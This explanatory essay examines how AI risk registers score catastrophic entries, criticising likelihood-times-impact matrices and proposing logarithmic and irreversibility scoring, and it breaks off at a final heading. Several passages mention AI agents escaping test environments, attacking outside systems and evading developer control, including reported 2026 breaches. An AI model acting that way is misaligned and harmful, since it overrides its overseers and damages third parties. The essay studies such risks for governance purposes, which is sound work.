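# Scoring irreversibility, uncertainty and confidence for catastrophic entries in AI risk registers

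## How an AI risk register scores its entries

A risk register is an organisation's list of things that could go wrong, with an owner, planned measures and usually a score for each one. Each risk on the list is an entry. IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, part of an oil-drilling glossary, quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a register as a "record of information about identified risks". That definition does not require scores, and under another ISO standard in the same glossary, a typical entry has a description, an action, a responsible party, a due date and a status. In practice most registers do include scores, because a busy director needs a long list of risks to be sorted. In an AI risk register, the entries concern a model or a system that runs on one, and an entry's score usually determines who has to look at it.

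Most organisations score an entry by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period, usually a year. Impact, which many standards call severity, is how bad the harm would be. The organisation rates each from 1 to 5, so scores run from 1 to 25. It also sets an escalation threshold, and any entry that scores at or above it must go to a more senior decision-maker. If an entry scores below the threshold, the people who own it can deal with it themselves.

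*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages, and a register's columns follow them fairly closely. Planning sets the criteria, including the threshold, ideally before anyone scores an entry. Identification provides the description, and analysis provides the likelihood and impact scores. Evaluation means comparing the resulting score with the threshold. Mitigation provides the planned measures.

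The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on cybersecurity risk registers. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes how to write risks as scenarios and record the likelihood and impact of each. A companion volume, *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), covers the columns for the response, its cost, its owner and its status. The four responses to a harmful risk are to accept it, avoid it by dropping the activity, transfer it (to an insurer, for example) or mitigate it with safeguards. A third volume explains how the registers of separate teams feed into a single register for the whole enterprise. Senior managers don't read every entry in every team's register, so the score usually determines which entries reach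 them.

### Who keeps one, and what goes in it

Companies that deploy other people's models fill their registers with fairly ordinary risks. Aona's *AI Risk Register Template*, a vendor's form for such companies, includes 30 ready-made entries, such as staff pasting customer records into a public chatbot, a supplier swapping the underlying model without notice, and a hiring tool turning out to be biased. The template is not a standard, but it uses a common type of scale. Its columns are identifier, category, description, affected systems, likelihood, impact, the product of likelihood and impact, controls, the person accountable for those controls, a second set of ratings, status and next review date.

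Aona has users score every risk twice, which is why there is a second set of ratings. Inherent risk is the risk before counting any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after counting them. In one ready-made entry, an attacker gets the credentials of an AI agent, a model that acts on other systems by itself, and can then do everything the agent is allowed to do. Aona rates this at likelihood 2 and impact 5, for an inherent score of 10. With controls such as short-lived credentials and anomaly detection, likelihood drops to 1 and impact stays at 5, for a residual score of 5.

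An entry's score determines how it is handled. Scores of 1 to 5 are green, which means the risk is acceptable with routine monitoring. Scores of 6 to 14 are amber, and the entry needs an owner, a treatment plan and a quarterly review. Scores of 15 or more are red, and the entry goes to leadership. If the residual score is still red, Aona wants either more treatment or a documented acceptance by someone senior enough to own the risk. The stolen credentials entry ends up green even though it has the worst impact rating on the scale.

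A developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, faces ordinary business risks, but its register also needs some entries that a retailer or a bank would not think to write. Someone might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or an agent might get out of its test environment and into other people's computers. For these entries, it matters a good deal whose harm the impact column counts. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which was written for product safety and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer scoring against its own objectives could count only lost revenue and legal bills when a model is stolen. Under the safety definition, it would count any harm the thieves went on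 to do to other people.

### What outsiders see instead

AI developers rarely publish a risk register, and they may not keep one under that name. Outsiders have to infer the scoring from other documents: safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities would trigger which safeguards; system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a particular model release; and risk reports, which present a developer's argument about how much danger its models pose at a given date.

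METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the first kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the standpoint of a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sorts models into tiers by capability. A model enters the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Entering a tier forces a decision, much as crossing an escalation threshold does in a register, but the tiers are based on capability alone and include no yearly likelihood of harm.

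California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. None of these duties requires developers to disclose a likelihood score, either publicly or to the state. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

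From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version before the signed law, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Those materials could plausibly include a risk register. Access to the register would not help with risks that no one has listed, because they have no score to examine. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios.

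### What "catastrophic" means in the frontier AI laws

The California statute also defines catastrophe, and other lawmakers have copied its definition. In AGORA's text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. People tend to shorten the first outcome to "50 deaths", which leaves out the injuries. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

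Size alone does not make an incident catastrophic in law. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

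The definition would therefore exclude a billion-dollar outage caused by an ordinary software fault. It also excludes harm from information that anyone could have found in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats all this almost word for word. In both states, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage, so a share-price crash alone cannot make an incident catastrophic. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day with a "virtually identical" definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress is considering several bills but has passed none, according to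 Tam's law-firm briefing, *United States*.

Legislators could have chosen a figure other than 50. An earlier version of the California bill used more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and METR's example framework uses more than 100 deaths for its chemical and biological tier. Still, the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds are becoming the usual ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill uses both. A Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism also uses both, and Stephen Casper, one of its authors, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group took them from the laws.

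These laws quantify the harm but not the likelihood, which makes scoring a register awkward. "Foreseeable and material" doesn't specify a percentage, so an entry that a developer rates at "1% a year" may still fall under the statute.

### An invented register with four entries

The register below and all its figures are invented. It belongs to an imaginary developer that also runs a customer-support chatbot. The impact column measures harm to anyone, inside or outside the company, in dollars to keep the arithmetic simple. A real scale would also need a line for deaths and injuries.

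| Rating | Likelihood | Impact of one occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 2% a year | trivial |
| 2 | 2% to 20% a year | less than $100,000 |
| 3 | 20% a year to about once a year | $100,000 to $10 million |
| 4 | several times a year | above $10 million, up to $1 billion |
| 5 | monthly or more often | above $1 billion |

The lower likelihood ratings give the probability of an event within a year, and the upper ones give its frequency, since it makes little sense to ask how probable a monthly event is. Entries scoring 12 or more go to the board, while the rest stay with their owners, who may accept the risk or add safeguards.

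| Entry | What could happen | How often | Loss each time | Likelihood × impact | Goes to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The support chatbot gives customers wrong refund advice | 5 times a year | $100,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes |
| B | The service goes down for a day | once a year | $5 million | 3 × 3 = 9 | No |
| C | Thieves take the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon | 1% a year | $10 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | No |
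| D | An agent under test attacks outside systems and does catastrophic damage | 5% a year | $2 billion | 2 × 5 = 10 | No |

Only the refund advice (entry A) reaches the directors. Its cost of $100,000 per incident is only just enough for an impact of 3; at $95,000, it would score 8 and stay with its owner. Under Aona's bands, where escalation starts at 15, none of the four entries would reach leadership, and the theft of the weights would be green.

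C and D are the catastrophic entries, those whose harm falls in the top impact category. Both would probably also fit the California definition if risks of 1% and 5% a year are material. C fits because the statute covers the storage of a model and the thieves get weapons help from it, and D fits because the agent carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful oversight.

D is also more plausible than it may look, because its first half has already happened. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette. The second half has not happened, going by the incident reports that the leading laboratories had disclosed, in which Baker Botts found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. The 5% is therefore a matter of judgement, and C's 1% is no firmer.

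An entry with an impact rating of 5 reaches the escalation threshold of 12 only when its likelihood rating reaches 3, which on this scale means 20% a year. This break-even likelihood is four times the estimate for D and twenty times the estimate for C.

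## Why likelihood times impact ranks catastrophic risks low

Lowering the escalation threshold would not fix the invented register, because the scores put the entries in the wrong order. With a threshold of 10 instead of 12, the agent that attacks outside systems (entry D) would reach the board. But the theft of the weights (entry C) scores only 5, and if the threshold were low enough to include it, the board would receive every entry in the register.

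### What the categories merge

The lowest likelihood rating covers everything under 2% a year. A theft with a 1% chance and a theft with a one-in-a-million chance both get a 1, although the first is 10,000 times as likely. Expected yearly loss is the yearly probability or frequency of an event multiplied by the loss each time. C's expected loss would be $10,000 a year at one in a million and $100 million a year at 1%, but C scores 5 in both cases.

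The same thing happens at the top of the impact scale. Any loss above $1 billion gets a 5, so D's $2 billion loss gets the same score as human extinction. Risk analysts call it range compression when very different quantities get the same rating. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a 2014 Society of Petroleum Engineers review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives an example from drilling. The top category on one typical scale starts at $20 million, so a loss just above that gets the same rating as a $50 billion loss, which is about what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

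Because the impact scale stops at 5, an entry with likelihood 1 cannot score above 5. Even a 19% yearly chance of human extinction would score only 10 and stay with the entry's owner.

### Multiplying ranks

The ratings from 1 to 5 are ranks, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal, and Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on one. People multiply the ratings anyway, though they would never multiply labels such as "high" and "moderate".

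C's loss is 2,000 times that of B, the day-long outage, but its impact rating is 5 rather than 3, which raises the score by only two thirds. C is also 100 times less frequent, so its likelihood rating is 1 rather than 3, which cuts the score to a third. The hundredfold drop in frequency therefore outweighs the 2,000-fold rise in loss in the score, and C gets 5 against B's 9.

Thomas and his co-authors measure this distortion with a "lie factor", the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in its score. A scale with no distortion would have a lie factor of 1. The lie factor between the losses of B and C is about 3,000. In one published oil-industry matrix, it averaged 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probabilities.

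The ranking also depends on whether 1 is the best or worst rating. Some organisations number their categories downwards, so that 1 is the worst and the lowest product is the top priority. If the invented register changed only its numbering in this way, D would come first with 4, followed by C with 5, the refund advice (A) with 6 and B with 9. C would move from last place to second. Thomas and colleagues found the same reversal in a published drilling example. With ascending numbers, a 40% chance of losing drilling fluid scored 20, a 10% chance of a well-control problem scored 15, and a 5% chance of a blowout scored 12. With descending numbers, the blowout came first. They argue that neither convention has any scientific basis. Five of the 30 papers they reviewed used descending numbers.

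### Expected loss and the logarithmic repair

The table compares the two sets of scores with the expected yearly losses. Its last column gives the logarithms of those losses.

| Entry | Likelihood × impact | Same, with 1 as the worst rating | Expected yearly loss | Log of frequency + log of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refund advice | 12 (first) | 6 (third) | $0.5 million | 5.7 |
| B: day-long outage | 9 (third) | 9 (last) | $5 million | 6.7 |
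| C: theft of weights | 5 (last) | 5 (second) | $100 million | 8.0 |
| D: agent attacks outside systems | 10 (second) | 4 (first) | $100 million | 8.0 |

The only entry that reaches the board has the smallest expected loss, 200 times smaller than C's or D's.

If the categories are roughly logarithmic, as most are, there is a simple repair, which is to add instead of multiplying. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it, so the logarithm of $10 billion is 10 and the logarithm of 1% is −2. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

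log(frequency × loss) = log(frequency) + log(loss)

For C that gives −2 + 10 = 8, an expected loss of 10^8 dollars, or $100 million, a year. D also scores 8 (−1.3 + 9.3), while B scores 6.7 (0 + 6.7) and A scores 5.7 (0.7 + 5). Each extra point means a tenfold increase in expected loss. If the developer sent every entry scoring 7 or above to the board, meaning $10 million a year or more, only C and D would go. C's break-even likelihood would fall from 20% a year to 0.1%.

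Adding the existing category numbers would not be enough, because A and D would tie at 7, and B and C at 6. The impact categories go up in hundredfold steps and the likelihood categories in roughly tenfold ones, so a step in impact should count twice. This gives D 12, C 11, A 10 and B 9, which puts the catastrophic entries on top. But A still ranks above B, because their losses fall at opposite ends of the same impact category, and extinction still scores no higher than a $2 billion loss. A developer therefore needs more categories at both ends, or it can drop the categories and add the logarithms of the estimates.

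Car safety engineers already add ranks. Under ISO 26262, as Krisper describes it, they rate a hazard's severity, the exposure to it and how controllable it is on roughly logarithmic scales, then add the ranks to find how strict the development requirements must be. He still finds a problem with borderline ratings, because changing one by a single rank can halve the development effort.

### Cox's results and their conditions

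The best-known criticism of these scores is mathematical. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) studied risk matrices, grids with likelihood along one side, impact along the other and a priority, usually a colour, in each cell. The invented register's 25 combinations of ratings form such a grid, with two priorities instead of three colours.

Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. The failures include ties as well as pairs ranked in the wrong order. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. For the simplest grid, it assumes that likelihood and impact are independent and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Two risks with the same colour can then be ranked only by guessing,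 and two with different colours can be ranked in the wrong order because lines of equal risk are curved while the cell borders are straight.

He then asked what a matrix would need in order to get at least the extremes right, and proposed three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small rise in likelihood and impact never takes a risk straight from green to red.
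- Cells that cover equal risks get the same colour, at least for red and green.

The invented register fails the first condition. A and B are in neighbouring cells, with A above the threshold and B below it, but B's expected loss is ten times A's.

A matrix that meets all three conditions still ranks unlikely catastrophes low. Cox proved that its whole lowest-likelihood row must be green, whatever the impact, and that nothing in the second row can be red. This is because the lowest row runs down to a likelihood of zero, so even its worst-impact cell contains some tiny risks. A designer who follows the rules will therefore still colour C green. But the proof assumes a maximum impact. If the top impact category is open-ended, as it is in most registers, the worst-impact cell in that row contains both negligible risks and some of the largest risks on the grid, so no single colour is right for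 it.

Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when the frequency of risks falls as their severity rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out his example, in which the matrix has two categories on each axis and frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and each axis is split at 0.5, a risk with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and a product of 0.09, but it is rated medium because its severity is high. A risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a larger product, 0.14, but it is rated low. With these numbers, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank about half of them correctly.

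Tail risks usually fit this condition, since the worst events tend to be the rarest. In the invented register, the larger an entry's loss, the less often it happens. The four entries make six pairs, but C and D have equal expected losses, so only five pairs have a correct order. The scores get one of the five right, placing D above B. Four invented entries are only an illustration, but they show how easily the scores can misrank risks.

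Negative correlation alone doesn't explain why catastrophes rank low, though. In Cox's small example, the matrix overrates the rare, severe risk. The same thing happens in another of his examples, which Krisper retells. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, and a leak of ten pounds once a week loses ten, but a US military standard would probably rate the second leak higher. C and D rank low because their losses are far past the point where a larger loss stops raising the impact score, while their rarity still lowers the likelihood score.

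Vatanpour and her co-authors also tested Cox's claim on real data, the frequencies of 12 infections that Canadians could have caught from blood transfusions between 1987 and 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.81. Range compression was clear, with risks in the "low" category differing by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix's colours did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order. The researchers had to generate four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones to produce a reversal. They concluded that the theoretical concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. Their data included no high risks, most likely because blood services had already worked on those risks, so the test could not cover the part of the grid that matters most for an AI register.

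### Matrices in the oil industry

To see how professionals use risk matrices in practice, Thomas and his co-authors searched a library of petroleum-engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned them. They dropped those from before 2000, kept the ones that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removed repeated examples, which left 30. Because these papers all recommend matrices, they are evidence of what the industry held up as good practice, but not of how a typical oil company works.

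All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight ranked a cell for rare, severe outcomes below cells with smaller expected losses, which is the fault that matters most here. In the review's example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million (an expected loss of $12.5 million) is in a yellow cell, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million (an expected loss of $11.25 million) is in a red one. Managers who follow the colours would spend money first on the risk with the smaller expected loss.

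The definitions of the category labels also varied between papers. One paper defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years. When the reviewers varied the category widths in the drilling example, the ranking of the three outcomes changed in three of the four set-ups they tried.

The review also checked for centring, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of probability ratings fell in the middle categories, against 52% of consequence ratings. On a five-point scale with 2, 3 and 4 as the middle, an even spread would put 60% of ratings there. Centring probably does not push catastrophic risks down the ranking, because someone who avoids a likelihood of 1 and writes 2 doubles the entry's score.

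### How people read a matrix

Directors often see the grid without the estimates behind it, so it matters whether people can read a grid. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments, with 1,426 and 1,273 members of the British public. Participants compared hypothetical flood risks using the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, which rise in roughly fivefold steps from "less than 0.2%" to "greater than 25%".

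In the first experiment, each person saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that depended on knowing that the scales were not linear. Scores were poor in every group. The standard matrix averaged 7.60 and the text 7.21, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the matrix with growing cells beat the text, and only slightly, with an average of 7.75.

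In the second experiment, some participants saw categories numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one below. People with the ordinary labels averaged 7.61 out of 18, and people with the geometric labels averaged 10.39. The advantage was smaller but still clear after the researchers removed the questions that participants could answer by reading the ratio off the axis. Geometric labels also make multiplication legitimate, since multiplying powers of five is the same as adding their logarithms.

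It is uncertain how far this carries over to a boardroom, because most participants had little experience with matrices and each matrix showed only one or two risks. Still, people who knew that each step was a fivefold increase got fewer than half of the comparisons right when the labels ran from 1 to 5, as they do in most registers.

The UK bands also show how much scores depend on where a designer sets the boundaries. If the invented register used these bands for likelihood, A and B would both score 15. C's 1% and D's 5% fall exactly on boundaries, so C would score 10 or 15 and D would score 15 or 20. Whether the board heard about the theft of the weights would depend on whether someone rounded up or down.

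Colour adds another distortion. The same Cambridge group, the Winton Centre, reports in a leaflet that people favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people did so most. On the invented register, cutting the cost of each refund error by $5,000 saves only $25,000 a year but moves A below the threshold. Cutting the chance of theft from 1% to 0.01% reduces C's expected loss by $99 million a year but leaves its score at 5, so a manager who wants to show progress would work on the refunds.

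### The case for keeping matrices

Risk matrices have defenders. In *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach*, the risk consultants Nicholls and Carroll (2017) call the matrix one of the most favoured tools in the field because it looks simple and transparent, though they acknowledge that professionals still dispute its use. When Bratvold presented the oil review, some practitioners accepted the flaws but said matrices were good for communication, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. He answered that matrices lead people into "the wrong conversation". Vatanpour and colleagues argue that organisations should keep the matrix, understand its faults and use it to inform decisions but not to determine them.

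A team can fill in a likelihood-times-impact matrix in an afternoon, without data or a statistician, and the discussion this prompts has some value if it would not otherwise have happened. But most of the work is in estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Once a team has written down "1% a year" and "$10 billion", adding the logarithms of the two numbers takes no more effort, and replacing them with ratings of 1 and 5 only discards information. Ratings do save work when a team can't put any number on a risk, but multiplying them then makes even less sense.

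The claim about a shared language is weaker. The meaning of "frequent" varied across the oil papers, and defining such terms may not help much. Thomas and his co-authors cite an experiment in which participants read "very likely" as anything from 43% to 99%, even though guidelines set it at above 90%. The claim still has some support, because in the British experiments matrices helped people understand risks slightly better than text did on some measures.

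Defenders can also say that a matrix is meant only to separate big risks from small ones, not to rank them finely. This is a fair answer to Cox's figure of 10%, which counts every tie against the matrix, and the blood-transfusion data give it some support. It does not help a register with an escalation threshold, where separating big risks from small ones determines who sees them. The invented register fails at this coarse task because it puts a $0.5 million risk above the threshold and two $100 million risks below it. A matrix is a reasonable way to start a discussion but a bad way to decide which risks reach the board, at least for risks with losses far beyond the top of its scale.

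### What expected loss leaves out

Thomas and his co-authors would replace matrices with decision analysis, and Krisper with fully quantitative methods that use ranges and probability distributions. Either would put C and D above A and B. A plain ranking by expected loss would too, but it would leave out two things a board ought to know.

One thing expected loss leaves out is whether the harm can be undone. If the developer lost $100 million every year to card fraud, the fraud would have the same expected loss as the theft of the weights. But the company can budget for fraud, watch it in the accounts and spend more on prevention when it rises. The theft would cost nothing in about nine decades out of ten, and then $10 billion at once, and nobody could get the copied weights back. Expected loss is a long-run average, which is a good guide when losses are small enough for the good years to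 make up for the bad ones. Good years cannot make up for a pandemic, and human extinction would leave no later years in which to recover.

The other is how uncertain the estimate is. The developer can count refund complaints, so A's five a year is close to a fact, but C's 1% is not. The expected loss is $10 million a year if the true figure is 0.1% and $1 billion if it is 10%, and a single theft might also cost much less or much more than $10 billion. Yet C's logarithmic score of 8.0 looks as reliable as A's 5.7. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that their own geometric labels could likewise make a rough assessment look more precise than it is. The figure of $100 million a year also doesn't show that C's 1% is a guess. A board that knew this might sensibly pay for a better estimate before anything else, or tighten security at once because the guess could be ten times too low.

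## Scoring irreversibility

A register could distinguish card fraud from stolen model weights with a column for irreversibility, meaning how hard a harm is to undo or repair. Irreversibility is hard to define because it could refer to how long a harm lasts, whether anyone can restore the victims to their earlier condition, or whether the people whose decision led to the harm can reverse that decision.

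### Duration, repair and withdrawal

Whether a harm can be repaired is a separate question from how long it lasts and whether the developer can withdraw the system. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose, its developer can switch it off within minutes, but nobody can revive the patient. If an agent deletes a town's land records and clerks have to retype them from paper, the harm may last for years but still be fully repaired. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, even if nobody ever uses them to do harm.

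Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible decision, because deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded. The harm depends on what those people do with them. Theft puts the developer in much the same position. The police might conceivably recover every stolen copy, but the developer could never be sure that they had. The danger may still fade with time, since five-year-old weights might add little to what anyone can get from newer public models.

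Loss of control over a system is harder to score, because the label covers very different situations. If an agent escapes to a single rented server, the company that owns the server can turn it off, but perhaps nobody can once it has copied itself to thousands of machines in many countries. In either case, the victims might have lost money, which someone can repay, or their lives. A scorer therefore needs a specific scenario to judge reversibility.

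Entrenched power can make otherwise reversible harms hard to undo. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, includes among the worst outcomes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Such a regime need not kill anyone, and a later government could in principle free its prisoners and return what it took. But part of the harm is that the people who would have to undo it have lost the power to do so.

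Grey and Segerie use recovery to separate their two highest levels of severity. Catastrophic risks affect roughly 10% of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, and existential risks do not. (Their catastrophes are therefore far larger than those in the California statute.) One of their examples of a catastrophe is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. Europe recovered, although the deaths were irreversible, so a score for irreversibility means little unless the scorer states whose recovery it measures. In an existential catastrophe, neither humanity nor the victims recover. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody could then learn from the failure and build better safeguards, which leaves prevention as the only strategy.

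### Scales already in use

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out how companies should treat the people they affect. Their commentary, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, bases the severity of an impact on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how serious the harm is, and scope is how many people it reaches. Taken literally, "irremediable" is a yes-or-no term, so it distinguishes a death from an unpaid wage but does little to rank the harms in between.

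The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights organisation, made this a matter of degree for AI. HUDERIA, its voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, keeps scale and scope but replaces "irremediable character" with reversibility. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) defines reversibility as how far anyone can restore the affected people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, and how much effort that would take. Death can't be reversed even in this sense, but a bank that wrongly refused someone a mortgage might be able to help them buy a similar house even though it can't give back the original one.

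HUDERIA also takes into account who is harmed, because the effort needed to overcome the same harm varies with a person's age, position in society and circumstances. In the invented register, wrong refund advice (entry A) means a three-week wait for $100 for most customers, but a customer who needed the money for rent might lose a home. An assessor who thinks only of the typical customer would call the harm fully reversible.

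The Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology lets authorities and project teams decide whether to use numbers, categories or rules, so two teams could both follow it and produce scores that can't be compared. It includes the time frame of an impact under scope, along with the number of people affected, so a team that wants duration in its own column has to separate it from scope.

Environmental risk assessment already distinguishes persistency from irreversibility. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, build on an approach that the German Advisory Council on Global Change published in 2000, and their criteria go well beyond likelihood and damage. They define persistency as how far the damage extends in time, which they treat as a question of justice between generations. Damage is irreversible if nobody can restore the situation to its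 earlier state. Their examples of possible restoration are replanting a forest and cleaning polluted water. A felled forest would therefore count as persistent but reversible damage, since it can be replanted but may take a century to grow back. A third criterion, the delay between the initial event and the damage, has more to do with speed of onset.

Klinke and Renn ask whether the state of the world can recover, while the human-rights scales, including HUDERIA's, consider whether the people harmed can recover. After an oil spill, the water might be clean within ten years even if a fisherman never gets back the boat and trade he lost. The human-rights anchor is usually better for an AI register, because few AI harms have a "situation" separate from the people in it. Damage to institutions may be an exception. For democracy and the rule of law, HUDERIA suggests giving weight to wide and long-lasting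 effects on institutions and society.

None of these definitions covers whether the developer can withdraw its decision. Several recent proposals for scoring AI agents define reversibility almost entirely in terms of whether a decision or action can be undone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates an agent on twelve dimensions, one of which is the ability to undo its actions. The levels are fully reversible, partially reversible, and "irreversible or cascading". The last level combines two different things, since a cascade of failures can spread widely and still be repairable.

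*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, is more finely graded. It gives each type of action a default value between 0 and 1:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Writing to a file that keeps its earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Writing to a file that does not | 0.60 |
| Deleting something that someone can restore | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
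| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

An organisation is supposed to change these defaults when it has backups, transaction logs or an approval step, which is useful because the same command can be harmless on one system and ruinous on another. But the numbers have no unit, so it's unclear what the difference between 0.90 for a payment and 0.80 for an email means. A $5 payment also starts with the same value as a $5 million one.

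The score of zero for reading is a bigger problem for frontier developers. Reading a secret changes nothing on the system that holds it, but nobody can take the secret back once it reaches an outsider. The closest match for sending a model's weights to a stranger is an outside message, which scores 0.80, lower than a bank transfer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* is about losses that a customer could claim on insurance, so it may not need to handle this case.

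*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also sorts agents by what they can do and whether anyone can undo it. It classes moving funds and filing a report with a regulator as irreversible. Changing access permissions is "irreversible and risk-amplifying" because it can give the agent new powers. Judged on actions alone, an autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. But the proposal explicitly leaves out data leaks and theft through security flaws, so a developer that used it for a register would miss the theft of the weights (entry C).

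### Catastrophic factors in AI impact ratings

NIST's older guidance on information security rates impact from "very low" to "very high". Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, proposed adapting that scale for AI so that an assessor would notice possible catastrophes. They kept NIST's wording for each category almost intact and added a list of factors under "high" that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

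- failures that hit several critical services together because they rely on the same model
- harms that accumulate or compound across society, such as the same bias affecting a large part of a population
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, as with a general-purpose model, or a system that can help to improve AI systems themselves
- large harms from badly specified goals

The list doesn't include irreversibility. A biased lending model used by every bank in a country would fit the second factor, and a stolen model that helps to make biological weapons would fit the third. Both would rate at least "high", even though the banks could compensate most of the people they had refused. The category is also very wide, since a single death is enough for "high" under NIST's wording. "Very high" requires only multiple severe or catastrophic effects, so the scale has no upper limit,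 like the one in the invented register.

Barrett and colleagues give more useful advice elsewhere in the guidance. They tell assessors not to ignore a scenario merely because they can't yet measure its probability or consequences, and suggest asking whether any answers would change over a period longer than the next year. For irreversible harms, the answers often would change. One of the systemic risks they draw on is "accrued" risk, where an event that is improbable in the short term becomes fairly probable over a longer one. If the yearly chances in the invented register stayed the same and each year were independent, the theft of the weights would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in ten years, and the agent's attack on outside systems (entry D) would have about a 40% chance. Because nobody can repair the harm after even one occurrence, the chance over the whole period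 matters more than the yearly figure.

All four authors later helped write a fuller risk-management profile for general-purpose AI. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, published by CITRIS, a University of California research centre, describes Version 1.1 as the profile's first annual update. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a separate 67-page profile for AI agents came out in February 2026, and Jessica Newman is the only one of the four among its authors.

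### The value of keeping a choice open

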